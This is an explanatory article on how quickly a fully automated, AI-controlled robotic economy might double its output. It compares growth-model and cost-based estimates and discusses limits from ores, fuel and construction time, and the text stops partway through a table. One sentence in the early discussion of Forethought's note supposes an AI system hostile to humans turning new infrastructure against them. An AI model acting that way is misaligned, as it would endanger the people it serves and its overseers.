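# Doubling times of AI-driven robotic economies and the speed of their expansion into space

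## What a doubling time is and how an economy can reproduce itself

A robotic economy is a set of AI-controlled machines, factories, power plants and computers that can produce everything it needs to expand without human labour. No such economy exists. Researchers study the idea because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost, could presumably also control robots. Those robots could then build more robots and the mines, factories and power stations they need, so industry would grow by copying itself. The usual measure of how fast it grows is the doubling time, the time it takes to become twice as large.

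Physical output now doubles every few decades. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimated that a fully automated economy using American production methods could double its output roughly every year. Faster doubling makes a head start matter much more. At 3 per cent growth, a country two years ahead of an otherwise equal rival produces about 6 per cent more, but if output doubles every year, it produces four times as much.

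Davidson and Hadshar named this kind of very fast physical growth in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI. They had other reasons to care about the speed. New power plants and chip factories would feed back into AI, some research cannot speed up until someone builds the equipment for its experiments, and an AI system hostile to humans could use the new infrastructure against them sooner.

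### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows at a constant continuous rate g becomes e^(gt) times as large after t years. It has doubled when e^(gt) equals 2, so the doubling time is

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

At 3 per cent a year that is 0.693/0.03, or about 23 years. Binder's more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) gives two much higher rates for a fully automated economy. If factories keep their present hours, it grows at 0.56 a year and doubles in about 15 months. If existing plant runs around the clock, it grows at 0.79 a year and doubles in about 10.5 months. These are continuous rates, which compound within the year, so an economy growing at 0.56 is 75 per cent larger after a year, and one growing at 0.79 is 120 per cent larger. At 3 per cent, the difference between the continuous rate and the yearly increase is too small to notice.

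All of this assumes that the growth rate is constant, as it is under exponential growth. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 2, 4, 8 and 16 at the end of successive years. Under superexponential growth the rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The same quantity might reach 2 after 12 months, 4 after 18, 8 after 21 and 16 after 22.5. Growth that levels off looks exponential at first, then slows as it approaches a limit, as in the sequence 1, 1.8, 3.1, 4.7, 6.4, 7.8, 8.8, where the limit is 10.

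In the superexponential series, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. Some economic models behave this way. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data and capital accumulation reinforce each other until output becomes unbounded in finite time. No physical quantity can become infinite, so the sensible reading is that growth accelerates until it reaches some limit the model leaves out.

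### Why more machines do not speed up today's economy

A firm with a profitable factory can build a second one, but a whole country cannot double its economy every year or two by reinvesting, because the extra machines would have nobody to run them.

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains this through a short history of scarce inputs. Before industry, output depended on land and labour. Land limited output because, unlike the population, it could not grow. In the industrial age, output is Y = A F(K, L), where A is the level of technology, K is capital (machines, buildings, infrastructure) and L is labour. Capital can now multiply, while labour grows so slowly that economists usually take it as given.

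One model in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a paper from the research institute Epoch AI, gives labour a weight of 0.7 in production and capital 0.3. Doubling the machinery while the workforce stays the same then multiplies output by 2^0.3, a gain of 23 per cent. Ten such doublings give 1,024 times the machinery but only 8 times the output. Wear and tear also grows 1,024-fold, so long before the tenth doubling, replacing worn-out machinery takes all of the economy's savings.

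People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, by Binder's account, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Lasting growth has to come from better technology, which is why standard theory emphasizes new ideas.

### What changes when factories can make their own workers

Korinek's version of the equation for the age of AGI, Y = A F(K, L + M), adds a term M for machines that do human work, both computers and robots. The economy can produce these machines like any other product. If K and M both double, output doubles too, provided that raw materials and building sites keep up, and the next doubling of machinery raises output by the same proportion.

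Economists call this an AK model, because output is simply A × K. (A now means the output that one unit of capital yields in a year, a different quantity from the A above, and K covers robots and computers as well.) If the economy invests a share s of its output and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate

g = sA − δ

Suppose, purely for illustration, that capital worth 100 yields output worth 80 a year and that a tenth of it wears out.

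| Savings rate | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 1 year |
| 50% | 0.30 | 2.3 years |
| 25% | 0.10 | 7 years |
| 12.5% | 0 | never |

Some investment must replace worn-out capital before the rest can add to it, so halving the savings rate more than halves growth. An automated economy that consumed as large a share of its output as today's economy does would grow much more slowly than it could.

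Erdil and Besiroglu analysed a version with separate stocks of AI workers and ordinary capital. Part of investment buys AI workers at a cost of c each, and the rest buys ordinary capital. If the split stays fixed, the two stocks settle into a constant ratio, so output is again proportional to capital. Growth before depreciation is then proportional to s × c^(−0.7), so halving the cost of an AI worker raises this growth rate by about 60 per cent.

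They found that the economy grows by more than 30 per cent a year if c is below $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the savings rate. They estimated c at about $15,000, based on hardware prices and a best guess of 10^15 operations a second for the human brain, so a savings rate of 20 per cent is enough. But that figure covers only computing. Adding one $30,000 robot body per worker, the price Binder uses as an example, raises the required savings rate to about 43 per cent. That is high for a rich country, though perhaps not for one that could double its industry every couple of years by saving.

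None of this involves new technology. If part of the output also goes to research, and research makes every machine more productive, growth becomes superexponential. Erdil and Besiroglu showed that this happens even when returns to extra capital diminish somewhat, and even though new ideas are getting harder to find.

Machines may not need to do every job for an economy to reproduce itself. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, found AK-like behaviour in their model before automation reaches all tasks. Binder argues more simply that if humans must still do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of people. This assumes that the displaced workers can learn the remaining task, which is more plausible for bricklaying than for repairing chip-making equipment. Moving workers also only delays the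 labour shortage. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats physical capital, including computers and robots, as the next bottleneck once human thinking is no longer essential. The speed at which capital can reproduce then determines the growth rate.

### Factories that copy factories

A robotic economy reproduces as a whole network, in which mines supply smelters, smelters supply machine shops, and a plant somewhere along the chain makes welding arms. Individual robots do not need to be able to build copies of themselves, and researchers at Forethought think they probably will not be able to. A welding arm, for example, cannot refine copper.

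Networks like this already exist, though they include people. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) repeat an engineer's remark that the factories of the United States, as a system, can clearly make more of their own kind, since otherwise nothing would explain where they came from. Critics objected that such a system depends on humans, who reproduce by other means. Freitas and Merkle answered that an economy that produces all of its own structure counts as self-replicating whether humans or computers control it. That is a fair definition, but every doubling time for a robotic economy also depends on the separate assumption that AI can take over control.

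Closure is the share of a self-reproducing system's parts, materials and energy that the system can produce itself. A complex of factories might make 99 per cent of its own mass and import the rest as microchips. It would need 10 tonnes of chips to grow from 1,000 tonnes to 2,000, then 20 for the next doubling and 40 for the one after. If the supplier could ship only 10 tonnes a year, the complex could add at most 1,000 tonnes a year, so its growth would be linear instead of exponential.

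Chips are the standard example of a part that a small system does better to import. Freitas and Merkle note that producing a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment. Engineers call such imports "vitamin parts". Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had put attainable closure at 90 to 96 per cent. The last few per cent are hard because each machine added to make a missing part needs parts of its own, which the system may not be able to make either. Even a system that can make every kind of part must also make enough of each, fast enough to keep pace with everything else.

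### Physical output and GDP

Binder measures the doubling of physical output, in quantities such as tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity, and does not convert that output into gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces. The conversion depends on prices, which a self-copying industry would drastically change. Suppose people spend half their money on factory goods and half on services that only humans provide, and that factory output doubles in a year while its prices halve. Spending on factory goods stays the same. Statisticians correct for falling prices, but they weight each product by its share of spending, so real GDP would grow at about half the rate of factory output, and more slowly still if spending shifted towards the services.

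Physical output is also closer to what people worry about. The number of drones or power stations a country can build does not depend on what they sell for.

The measure is not purely physical, though, because the government tables behind Binder's estimate record purchases in dollars. He relies on the tables being detailed enough to track the underlying quantities. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* he uses energy production as the best single stand-in for the size of the economy. Much of the economic literature uses GDP instead. Erdil and Besiroglu, for example, define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30 per cent above its previous peak within a year. A GDP growth rate and a doubling time for industry can both be right even when they look very different.

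### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics of self-reproducing economies dates from the late 1930s, when John von Neumann published a simple model of economic growth. *Von Neumann's growth model* (De Martino, Marinari and Romualdi, 2012) describes it as a closed system in which each process turns some goods into others, doubling the inputs doubles the outputs, and every input must come from the previous period's production. Von Neumann wanted to find the largest factor by which all the goods could grow together. This is now called the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its surplus.

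About ten years later, von Neumann turned to machines that reproduce. Taylor and Dorin's history, *From Idea to Reality*, describes his design, in which one unit builds whatever machine an instruction tape describes, a second copies the tape, and a third coordinates the other two. Given a description of itself, the machine produces a duplicate, complete with instructions. Von Neumann left out fuel, energy and repair, so the design doesn't provide a growth rate. In 1980, a NASA summer study examined how to engineer self-reproducing machines. Its results included the plan for a self-expanding lunar factory that Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe.

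In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) fitted two million years of estimated world product with three exponential phases, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. If the pattern held once more, the economy might double in days in the next phase, though Hanson wrote that the evidence only "weakly suggests" this. In a draft from May 2000, his preferred version of the model gave a doubling time of one to two and a half weeks, while another version that fitted the data almost as well gave anything from under three weeks to four years. The past transitions are too few to settle how fast the next phase would grow, and they do not explain what would cause the faster growth.

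Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) adds machines that can substitute for people to a standard growth model. Growth rises from 4.3 per cent a year, a doubling in 16 years, to 45 per cent, a doubling in 18 months. If a few jobs stay exclusively human, and labour's weight in production is 0.05 instead of 0.25, the doubling takes 27 months. Hanson called his parameters conservative, but nearly all of the increase in growth depends on one of them, the assumption that computer prices halve every two years. With constant computer prices, his formula gives growth of about 4.3 per cent, even with machine workers.

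The reason is that Hanson assumed diminishing returns to all inputs taken together, so that doubling the number of machines and workers less than doubles output. The AK model assumes no diminishing returns. Hanson's version is more plausible if land, ores or energy will run short as industry expands, and the AK model is more plausible if their cost will stay a small share of total costs.

More recent estimates are based on existing industry. In what they describe as a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought use the output of American factories and the price of robots to put the first doubling at about a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), which contains Binder's full calculation, also gives about a year. The agreement is some evidence for that figure, but the two estimates are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting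 the factory-output method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments.

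## Estimates from factory output and robot prices

Davidson and Hadshar reached their figure of about a year through two short calculations in an appendix to the Forethought note. One compares the annual output of American factories with the factories' value. The other estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its price. Both assume today's physical technology and cheap, abundant AI that can control machines as well as people control their bodies.

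### How fast factories could pay for more factories

If a factory worth $1 billion produces $1 billion of value a year, all in the form of new factories and equipment, the stock of factories could double in a year. If it produces half as much, doubling takes two years. The doubling time is therefore the value of the capital divided by its yearly value added, meaning sales minus the cost of materials and services bought from other firms. (Forethought's summary table prints the fraction upside down, though the worked example has it the right way round.)

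Forethought's note uses value added of $2.6 billion and capital of $5.4 billion for American manufacturing in 2022, but both figures should be in trillions. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025) gives value added of $2,684.5 billion, and CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives fixed assets of $5,464.2 billion.

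Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a doubling time of 2.1 years, assuming that the new factories produce nothing until the doubling is complete. If each factory instead starts producing as soon as it is built, capital grows at 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and doubles in about 1.4 years.

In the growth formula g = sA − δ, the calculation sets the savings rate s to 1 and wear δ to zero. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, growth would fall to 0.38 and doubling would take 1.8 years. On the other hand, the capital figure may be too high for this purpose, because it may include research and software as well as buildings and machines. A second plant making the same drug, for example, would not need new research. The chemical industry, which includes drug makers, holds $1.49 trillion of the capital, more than the machinery, vehicle and primary metals industries combined.

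Excluding factories that make goods such as food, medicine and paper, which are no use for building more factories, changes the estimate little. Makers of durable goods, such as metals, machinery, vehicles and electronics, produced $1.40 trillion in 2022 with $2.65 trillion of capital, which gives a doubling time of 1.9 years before compounding.

A bigger problem is that manufacturers buy from other industries, which differ widely in how much capital they need for their output. In the same official figures, mining has $2.0 trillion of capital and produces $461 billion a year, so it needs more than four years to produce the value of its own capital, while construction needs five months. A growing economy needs both mining and construction, and a ratio for manufacturing alone doesn't show in what proportion, so Binder's calculation covers each industry separately.

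Davidson and Hadshar adjust their two-year estimate in both directions. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and building them faster may cost more, though Davidson and Hadshar consider this a small factor. Their estimate also treats labour as free, although it makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital today. Robots would probably cost less than people, and they could keep the factories running at night. Davidson and Hadshar expect the extra hours to outweigh the cost of the robots.

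The largest adjustment is for better management. They guess that very capable AI could get enough extra output from the same machines to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, from two years to 6–12 months, and they settle on roughly a year or less. They base this guess on differences between human workers and between firms. The best workers produce up to twice the average, and top firms about three times. Multiplying these would give a factor of six, which they think is too aggressive because new factories are hard to build quickly.

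The management factor is the weakest step in this estimate, because top firms owe some of their advantage to better equipment, which a better manager cannot provide immediately. Without that factor, the official data support a doubling time closer to one and a half or two years, before counting any gain from running factories at night.

### How soon a robot would earn its price

The second calculation starts from a thought experiment in which humanoid robots that can do any physical task arrive tomorrow, at today's robot prices, with an unlimited supply of AI to direct them. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot works three times as many hours as the average worker and is twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. Commercial humanoids cost roughly $30,000 to $150,000 to produce. At $100,000, a robot would earn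 back its price in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar do not take five months as the doubling time, because someone also has to build the robot factories. The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory, because the factory might make robots for ten years. If the whole system has to double in one year, the factory's full cost must be spread over that year's robots alone, so the charge per robot rises tenfold.

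Suppose $20,000 of the $100,000 price pays for the use of a factory that lasts ten years. Enough factory to make one robot a year then costs $200,000. If the stock of robots doubles in 13 months, each robot has to cover about $182,000 of factory and $80,000 of other costs. A robot that earns $240,000 a year takes 13 months to do this, so including the factory more than doubles the original estimate of five months.

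Construction speed is the other obstacle to doubling in five months. A new factory now takes one to two years to build and would have to be finished within weeks. Davidson and Hadshar call this a 50-fold speed-up and doubt it is possible without much better technology. They think both problems become less serious at a doubling time of about two years, so they raise the estimate to between one and two years.

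Davidson and Hadshar then halve this estimate, assuming that half the cost of making a robot pays for human thinking, which AI would provide almost for free. The result is again about a year or less. The halving seems generous, because cheaper engineering lowers the cost of a factory but does not necessarily halve the time needed to build it, and slow construction was one reason for the longer estimate. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method than on the first.

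The same appendix ends with a longer estimate, putting initial doubling times at "a few years, rather than months or decades", while the main text gives "on the order of a year". The factors listed just before the longer estimate, such as human help and the conversion of existing factories, would suggest faster doubling, so they do not explain the difference. It is safer to read the note as supporting a range from about one year to a few years.

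### Why payback time is not doubling time

Binder estimates a much shorter payback time. In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he values labour at $30 an hour, so a robot working nearly all of the 8,760 hours in a year does about $260,000 of work. If the robot costs $30,000 to produce, it pays for itself in six weeks. The yearly value is close to Forethought's $240,000, so almost all of the difference in payback time comes from the price of the robot.

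That price assumes mass production. Binder notes that the robot maker Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500 and that Tesla's reported target for a full-sized one is $20,000. He accepts that current robots may lack the dexterity and intelligence for the work, but expects advanced AI to solve this.

If robots doubled every six weeks, there would be about 400 times as many after a year, but each would have very little equipment to work with. A robot earns $30 an hour because it replaces a worker at a machine that already exists, and ten robots sharing one lathe produce little more than one robot does. Once robots are plentiful, an extra hour of robot work is worth much less, and output can grow only as fast as the economy builds lathes, furnaces, power stations and buildings.

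Under Binder's cost assumptions, robots are a small part of the capital that has to double. Replacing a dollar of yearly wages takes about 10 cents' worth of robot bodies, if the work is physical, and 5 cents' worth of data centre. American manufacturing has about $2 of capital for each dollar of value added. If wages make up half of value added, the robots and computers cost at most 7.5 cents for each dollar of value added, which is less than 4 per cent of the capital. Even if they were free, the rest of the capital would still take as long to build.

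Their price would matter more if it were much higher. When robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the technical calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a doubling time of just over two years at present factory hours, compared with about 15 months at Binder's usual prices. Binder nevertheless wrote that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly.

### Shulman's and Hanson's estimates

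The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar argument in a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, beginning with payback times. A graphics processor, the chip that runs most AI, costs tens of thousands of dollars and could earn that back in a few weeks by doing work worth $100 an hour. A $50,000 robot that does a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of factory work a year would earn back its price in some months.

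Shulman then distinguished this financial return from the time it takes to reproduce the equipment. He reasoned that a factory that now pays for itself over ten years would have to do so in one, which multiplies capital costs by about ten. Davidson and Hadshar later made the same correction. But Shulman expected savings of a similar size. Larger production runs, better designs and no longer paying wages for human thinking might cut the cost of a $50,000 robot to $5,000. These two effects would roughly cancel, so he expected the number of robots to double in less than a year at first, and then in a matter of months.

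The higher capital cost follows from arithmetic, but the tenfold saving is a judgement about what AI and mass production could achieve. As a rough calculation, suppose a robot earns $300,000 a year, its $50,000 price is entirely capital cost, and that cost now has to be recovered within one doubling instead of ten years. Robots could then double in about 5 months with a tenfold saving, 9 months with a threefold saving, and 15 months with none. Shulman's estimate of "less than a year" would therefore hold with a much smaller saving than he assumed, at least if construction can keep up.

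He also estimated how many robots existing industry could make. Car makers produce over 60 million vehicles a year, which have as much mass as a billion human-sized robots. People would do much of the early manual work, with AI coaching them through headsets. However, this production rate is of little use for estimating how quickly the factories themselves could double.

Hanson's 18 months has a different basis. His growth rate with machine workers is

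g = (a + wp) / (1 − k − w)

where a is the yearly improvement in general technology (0.01), p the rate at which computer prices fall (0.347, a halving every two years), k the weight of ordinary capital in production (0.5), and w the combined weight of labour and computers (0.27). The top of the fraction comes to 0.104 and the bottom to 0.23, so growth is 0.45 a year.

The denominator reflects how strongly returns diminish, and small changes to it greatly affect the doubling time. If both weights are a fifth higher, the denominator falls from 0.23 to 0.076, and Hanson's doubling time drops to less than six months. He also assumed that equipment never wears out and is ready for use as soon as someone pays for it, and both assumptions make growth faster.

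In another version, where technology improves with production experience, letting machines take over less than 4 per cent of labour's contribution cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. With slightly more automation, the model no longer has a steady growth rate. Hanson preferred the simpler version as the more conservative one. A model this sensitive can show that very fast growth is consistent with ordinary economic theory, but it is little help in estimating whether doubling would take six months or two years.

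Hanson's estimate of 18 months also does not confirm Forethought's estimate of one year, because his depends on computers getting ever cheaper, while Davidson and Hadshar hold physical technology fixed. Hanson supported his figure with an earlier projection of historical trends, whose median forecast was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. He warned that the uncertainty was large, and that date has passed without any such change.

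### Products that have doubled every two years

Forethought points out that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years at times of high demand. These precedents show that companies can quickly build factories and supply chains for a complicated product, even with human workers.

Growth rates for single products are weak evidence about a whole economy, because a small industry can buy almost everything it needs from a much larger one. A company that wants to double its output of electric cars orders more steel, machine tools and electricity, and hires workers from other firms, but its suppliers barely need to expand. If a product starts at 0.1 per cent of industrial output and doubles every two years while the rest of industry does not grow, its output matches the rest after 20 years. Long before then, its suppliers also have to double their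 output, including those that expand slowly, such as mines and power companies.

The three products are also well-known successes, chosen after the fact. According to the same note, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. That figure is no better as a guide to an automated economy, because people still had to build, program and find uses for those robots. Growth in single products is more informative about the early years of a robot boom, when robot makers could still draw on the rest of industry.

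| Estimate | Method | Main assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, factory output | Capital divided by yearly value added | US manufacturing in 2022; free labour; all output reinvested; no wear | 2.1 years, or 1.4 with compounding |
| Forethought, factory output, adjusted | As above | AI management shortens doubling by a factor of 2 to 4; factories run day and night | About 1 year or less |
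| Forethought, robot price | Robot cost divided by yearly value of its work | $100,000 robot; $240,000 a year; no new factories needed | 5 months (payback only) |
| Forethought, robot price, adjusted | As above, plus the cost and construction time of factories | AI halves the cost of making robots | About 1 year or less |
| Binder, robot price | Robot cost divided by yearly value of its work | $30,000 robot; $30 an hour, almost nonstop | 6 weeks (payback only) |
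| Shulman, Dwarkesh Podcast | Robot payback, corrected for factory costs | Tenfold savings offset tenfold higher capital costs | Under 1 year, then months |
| Hanson | Economic growth model | Computer prices halve every two years; no wear; instant production | 18 months; under 6 with higher production weights; 27 if some jobs stay human |
| Solar panels, smartphones, electric cars, from Forethought | Past growth of single products | Inputs available from a much larger economy | About 2 years |

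## The maximum growth rate computed from input-output tables

Von Neumann's growth model gives the highest rate at which all goods can grow together and the proportions of mining, construction, electricity and other industries needed to reach it. All goods have to grow at the same rate, because any good that grew more slowly would eventually limit the growth of the rest.

De Martino and colleagues state the problem in terms of a growth factor ρ. Each production process runs at some scale, and the total output of every good must be at least ρ times its total input. The maximum growth factor is the largest ρ that can meet this condition. If it is 1.5, the whole system can grow by half in each period. Goods that only just meet the condition are the bottlenecks. Any others are in surplus, and that surplus could go to consumers without slowing growth. Processes that would slow the expansion stay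 idle, so the solution also shows which processes to use.

### The equation

To apply this to a real economy, Binder used input-output tables, the official statistics on what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945, as Binder recounts, Leontief used his tables to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The tables give only each industry's average production method, so the problem reduces to finding the right proportions.

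In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the condition for every industry to grow at rate g amounts to

x − Ax − Dx = gBx

where x lists the yearly output of each industry in dollars, and the capital letters are tables with a row for each good and a column for each industry:

- A contains the intermediate inputs. The entry for steel and cars is the value of the steel that goes into one dollar's worth of cars.
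- D contains depreciation, meaning the goods that replace worn-out capital for each dollar of an industry's output.
- B contains the capital requirements. The entry for lathes and cars is the value of the lathes that a car factory must own to produce one dollar's worth of cars a year.

The left side is what remains of each good after production and repairs. The right side is the new capital all industries together need to grow at rate g. Household consumption and foreign trade are zero.

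For most mixes of industries the two sides do not match, with too much steel, for example, and too little cement. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices without negative entries, guarantees a highest rate, called the Von Neumann growth rate, and a mix of industries that can sustain it. With only one industry, the equation reduces to the AK formula, g = sA − δ, with the savings rate s at 100 per cent.

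The maximum growth rate matters even to real planners, who would want things other than growth. According to economists' turnpike theorems, the best way to have as much as possible of some product at a distant date is to grow the economy in this mix for most of the time and switch to the product near the end.

### An economy with two industries

Suppose an economy produces only machines and energy. To produce one dollar's worth of machines a year, a factory must own machines worth $0.80 and use $0.30 of energy. To produce one dollar's worth of energy a year, a power station must own machines worth $3.

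Each dollar of yearly machine output therefore ties up $0.80 of machines in the factory and another 0.30 × $3 = $0.90 in the power station. If nothing wears out, all new machines add to the stock, so

g = 1 / (0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.59

and the economy doubles in 14 months. If 8 per cent of the machines wear out each year, g falls to 0.51 and doubling takes 16 months.

The growth rate depends heavily on how machines are divided between factories and power stations. With $1.7 million of machines, the best division is $0.8 million in factories and $0.9 million in power stations, which yields $1 million of new machines a year, or 59 per cent growth before wear. If the factories instead have $1.2 million and the power stations $0.5 million, there is only enough energy to make $0.56 million of machines a year, and growth before wear falls to 33 per cent.

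Running the machines for twice as many hours halves the capital requirements, to $0.40 and $1.50. Energy use per machine stays the same. If the machines still wear out at 8 per cent a year, growth rises from 0.51 to 1.10, and the economy doubles in less than eight months. The growth rate more than doubles because the same yearly wear uses up a smaller share of a larger output.

Prices, however, do not affect g. If machines become half as expensive, one dollar's worth of them takes $0.60 of energy to make, while a dollar's worth of energy ties up only $1.50 of machines. The product is still 0.90, so g is unchanged. Tables in dollars can therefore give a physical growth rate if each industry makes one uniform product. Real industries make many different products, so tables that divide the economy into more industries are better.

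### Binder's data

Binder used the American tables for 2017, the most recent at full detail, and kept 398 industries. He needed to know how much capital each industry holds and what that capital consists of. The government publishes values for about 60 types of asset, such as metalworking machinery and warehouses, and he matched each type to the industry that makes it.

He counted equipment and buildings but left out the research and software that may have inflated Forethought's estimate of manufacturing capital. He also added about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power companies, which private firms need but do not own. This raised the total from $27 trillion to $34 trillion. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year and buildings 2 to 4 per cent.

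Binder added two industries to the official tables, robot manufacturing and AI data centres, to replace workers. Every industry must own robot bodies in proportion to its physical labour and buy computing in proportion to its total labour. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock does the work of about four full-time employees.

The price of computing is based on a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that 10^15 operations a second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. A server with eight current AI processors performs about 30 times as many. Since an employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, one server can replace about 130 employees. It costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. Binder writes that the server would pay for itself in about a week, but at the annual wage of $70,000 that he assumes, it would take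 two and a half weeks.

Binder revised these robot and computing costs on 9 May 2026, which lowered his growth rates somewhat. The revised rates are:

| Use of existing plant | Growth a year, free labour | Growth a year, central costs | Growth a year, tenfold costs | Doubling time, central costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current operations | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 15 months |
| Full capacity within present shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 12 months |
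| Emergency utilisation | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 10.5 months |
| Every hour of the week, no stops | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 6.6 months |

Emergency utilisation comes from a Census Bureau survey in which factories report how much they could produce in a national emergency, running around the clock but still stopping for maintenance and tool changes. Binder expects a robotic economy to operate between this level and the one in the last row. That seems reasonable for factories, but the survey does not cover mines, power stations or building sites, so he had to estimate their spare capacity from other statistics.

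He also assumes that a machine wears out at the same yearly rate however many hours it runs. If wear instead rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency utilisation and 9 points lower in the last row. Official depreciation figures also include some obsolescence, which would not occur if technology stood still, so the depreciation rate he uses could be too high or too low.

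The uncertainty about computing is wider than the tenfold test covers. Carlsmith's range spans four orders of magnitude, so the true requirement could be a hundred times his central figure. Each dollar of yearly wages would then require about $5 of data centre instead of 5 cents, and data centres alone would more than double the capital that American manufacturing needs.

The mix of industries that reaches these rates is very different from the present one. Construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent of output and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent. Together with metals, metal products, vehicles and electronics, they grow from a tenth of the economy to more than three-fifths. Robot manufacturing is only 1.4 per cent of output and data centres 0.5 per cent. An existing economy would need several years to shift to this mix.

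### Poorer ores

The equation assumes that the next tonne of copper takes no more equipment to mine than the last. In practice, miners take the richest deposits first, and ore with half the metal content requires digging and crushing twice as much rock for the same amount of metal. To test the effect on growth, Binder raised the capital that mines need per dollar of output and recalculated the growth rate at emergency utilisation.

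Higher costs of mining metals would slow growth only slightly. Even a 20-fold increase for copper, nickel, lead and zinc lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.75. Binder puts mining at about 1 per cent of output, so its costs can rise a long way before they slow the whole economy much. Over the first several doublings, he considers two- to threefold increases realistic for these four metals and about 1.5-fold for iron and other ores. Together these would lower the growth rate by about 0.02.

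Copper is the common metal whose supply is hardest to expand. Nearly all the copper ever mined, some 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the capital stock means mining roughly as much again. The marginal ore would then contain about 0.37 per cent copper, compared with 0.5 per cent today, and mines would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne. In an economy ten times as large, the ore would contain about 0.15 per cent copper and mines would need 3.3 times as much capital per tonne. Below about 0.1 per cent, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals instead of forming their own grains, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

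By the same reasoning, a tenfold economy would need about 7 billion more tonnes of copper. Estimated remaining resources, including undiscovered deposits, total only 5 to 6 billion tonnes, so much of the wiring would have to be aluminium, the most abundant metal in the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Rarer metals such as dysprosium, which strengthens magnets at high temperatures, have worse substitutes.

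An economy growing at 0.79 a year becomes ten times as large in about three years. Binder's depletion estimates stop at that size, so they support the growth rate for three or four doublings but provide little evidence about the rate at the tenth doubling.

### Running out of oil

Fossil fuels are a more serious problem. Growth would fall to 0.58 a year if oil and gas extraction needed five times as much capital, and to 0.23 if it needed 20 times as much.

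The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that a third of past production went into building today's capital stock, in uses such as smelting steel and making cement. Building the same amount again would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the oil that transport and other uses would burn in the meantime. An economy five times the present size would need at least 2,500 billion barrels, so oil would run short after about two doublings. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

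These totals apply to the whole world. A single country growing alone could double more times before reaching them, if other countries sold it the fuel.

Binder then replaced fossil fuels with electricity throughout the economy. Electric motors waste less energy than engines, so he assumed that one unit of electricity does the work of three units of fuel. Total electricity demand rises by 42 per cent. At emergency utilisation, a grid that uses a single technology gives the following growth rates:

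| Year of cost estimate | Solar, no storage | Solar with four hours of batteries | Wind | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 2030 (projected) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 2035 (projected) | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

Solar panels without storage could not run factories around the clock. Four hours of batteries would not last until morning, so the growth rates with batteries are probably still too optimistic for a purely solar grid. Nuclear power avoids this problem and gives a doubling time of about 17 months. A real grid would combine several sources and also need transmission lines and backup, which these figures leave out.

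### Waiting and consuming

Capital produces nothing while a factory is under construction, and the faster an economy grows, the more this delay reduces its growth rate. With an average delay of six months for buildings and about five weeks for equipment, Binder's rate at emergency utilisation falls from 0.79 to 0.66. If the delay for buildings is two years, the rate falls to 0.48. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders install materials throughout construction, some of them just before the factory opens. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gave each industry its own delay and obtained 0.68, so using the same two delays for every industry seems adequate.

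Adding the corrections one after another gives these growth rates:

| Correction | Current operations | Emergency utilisation | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
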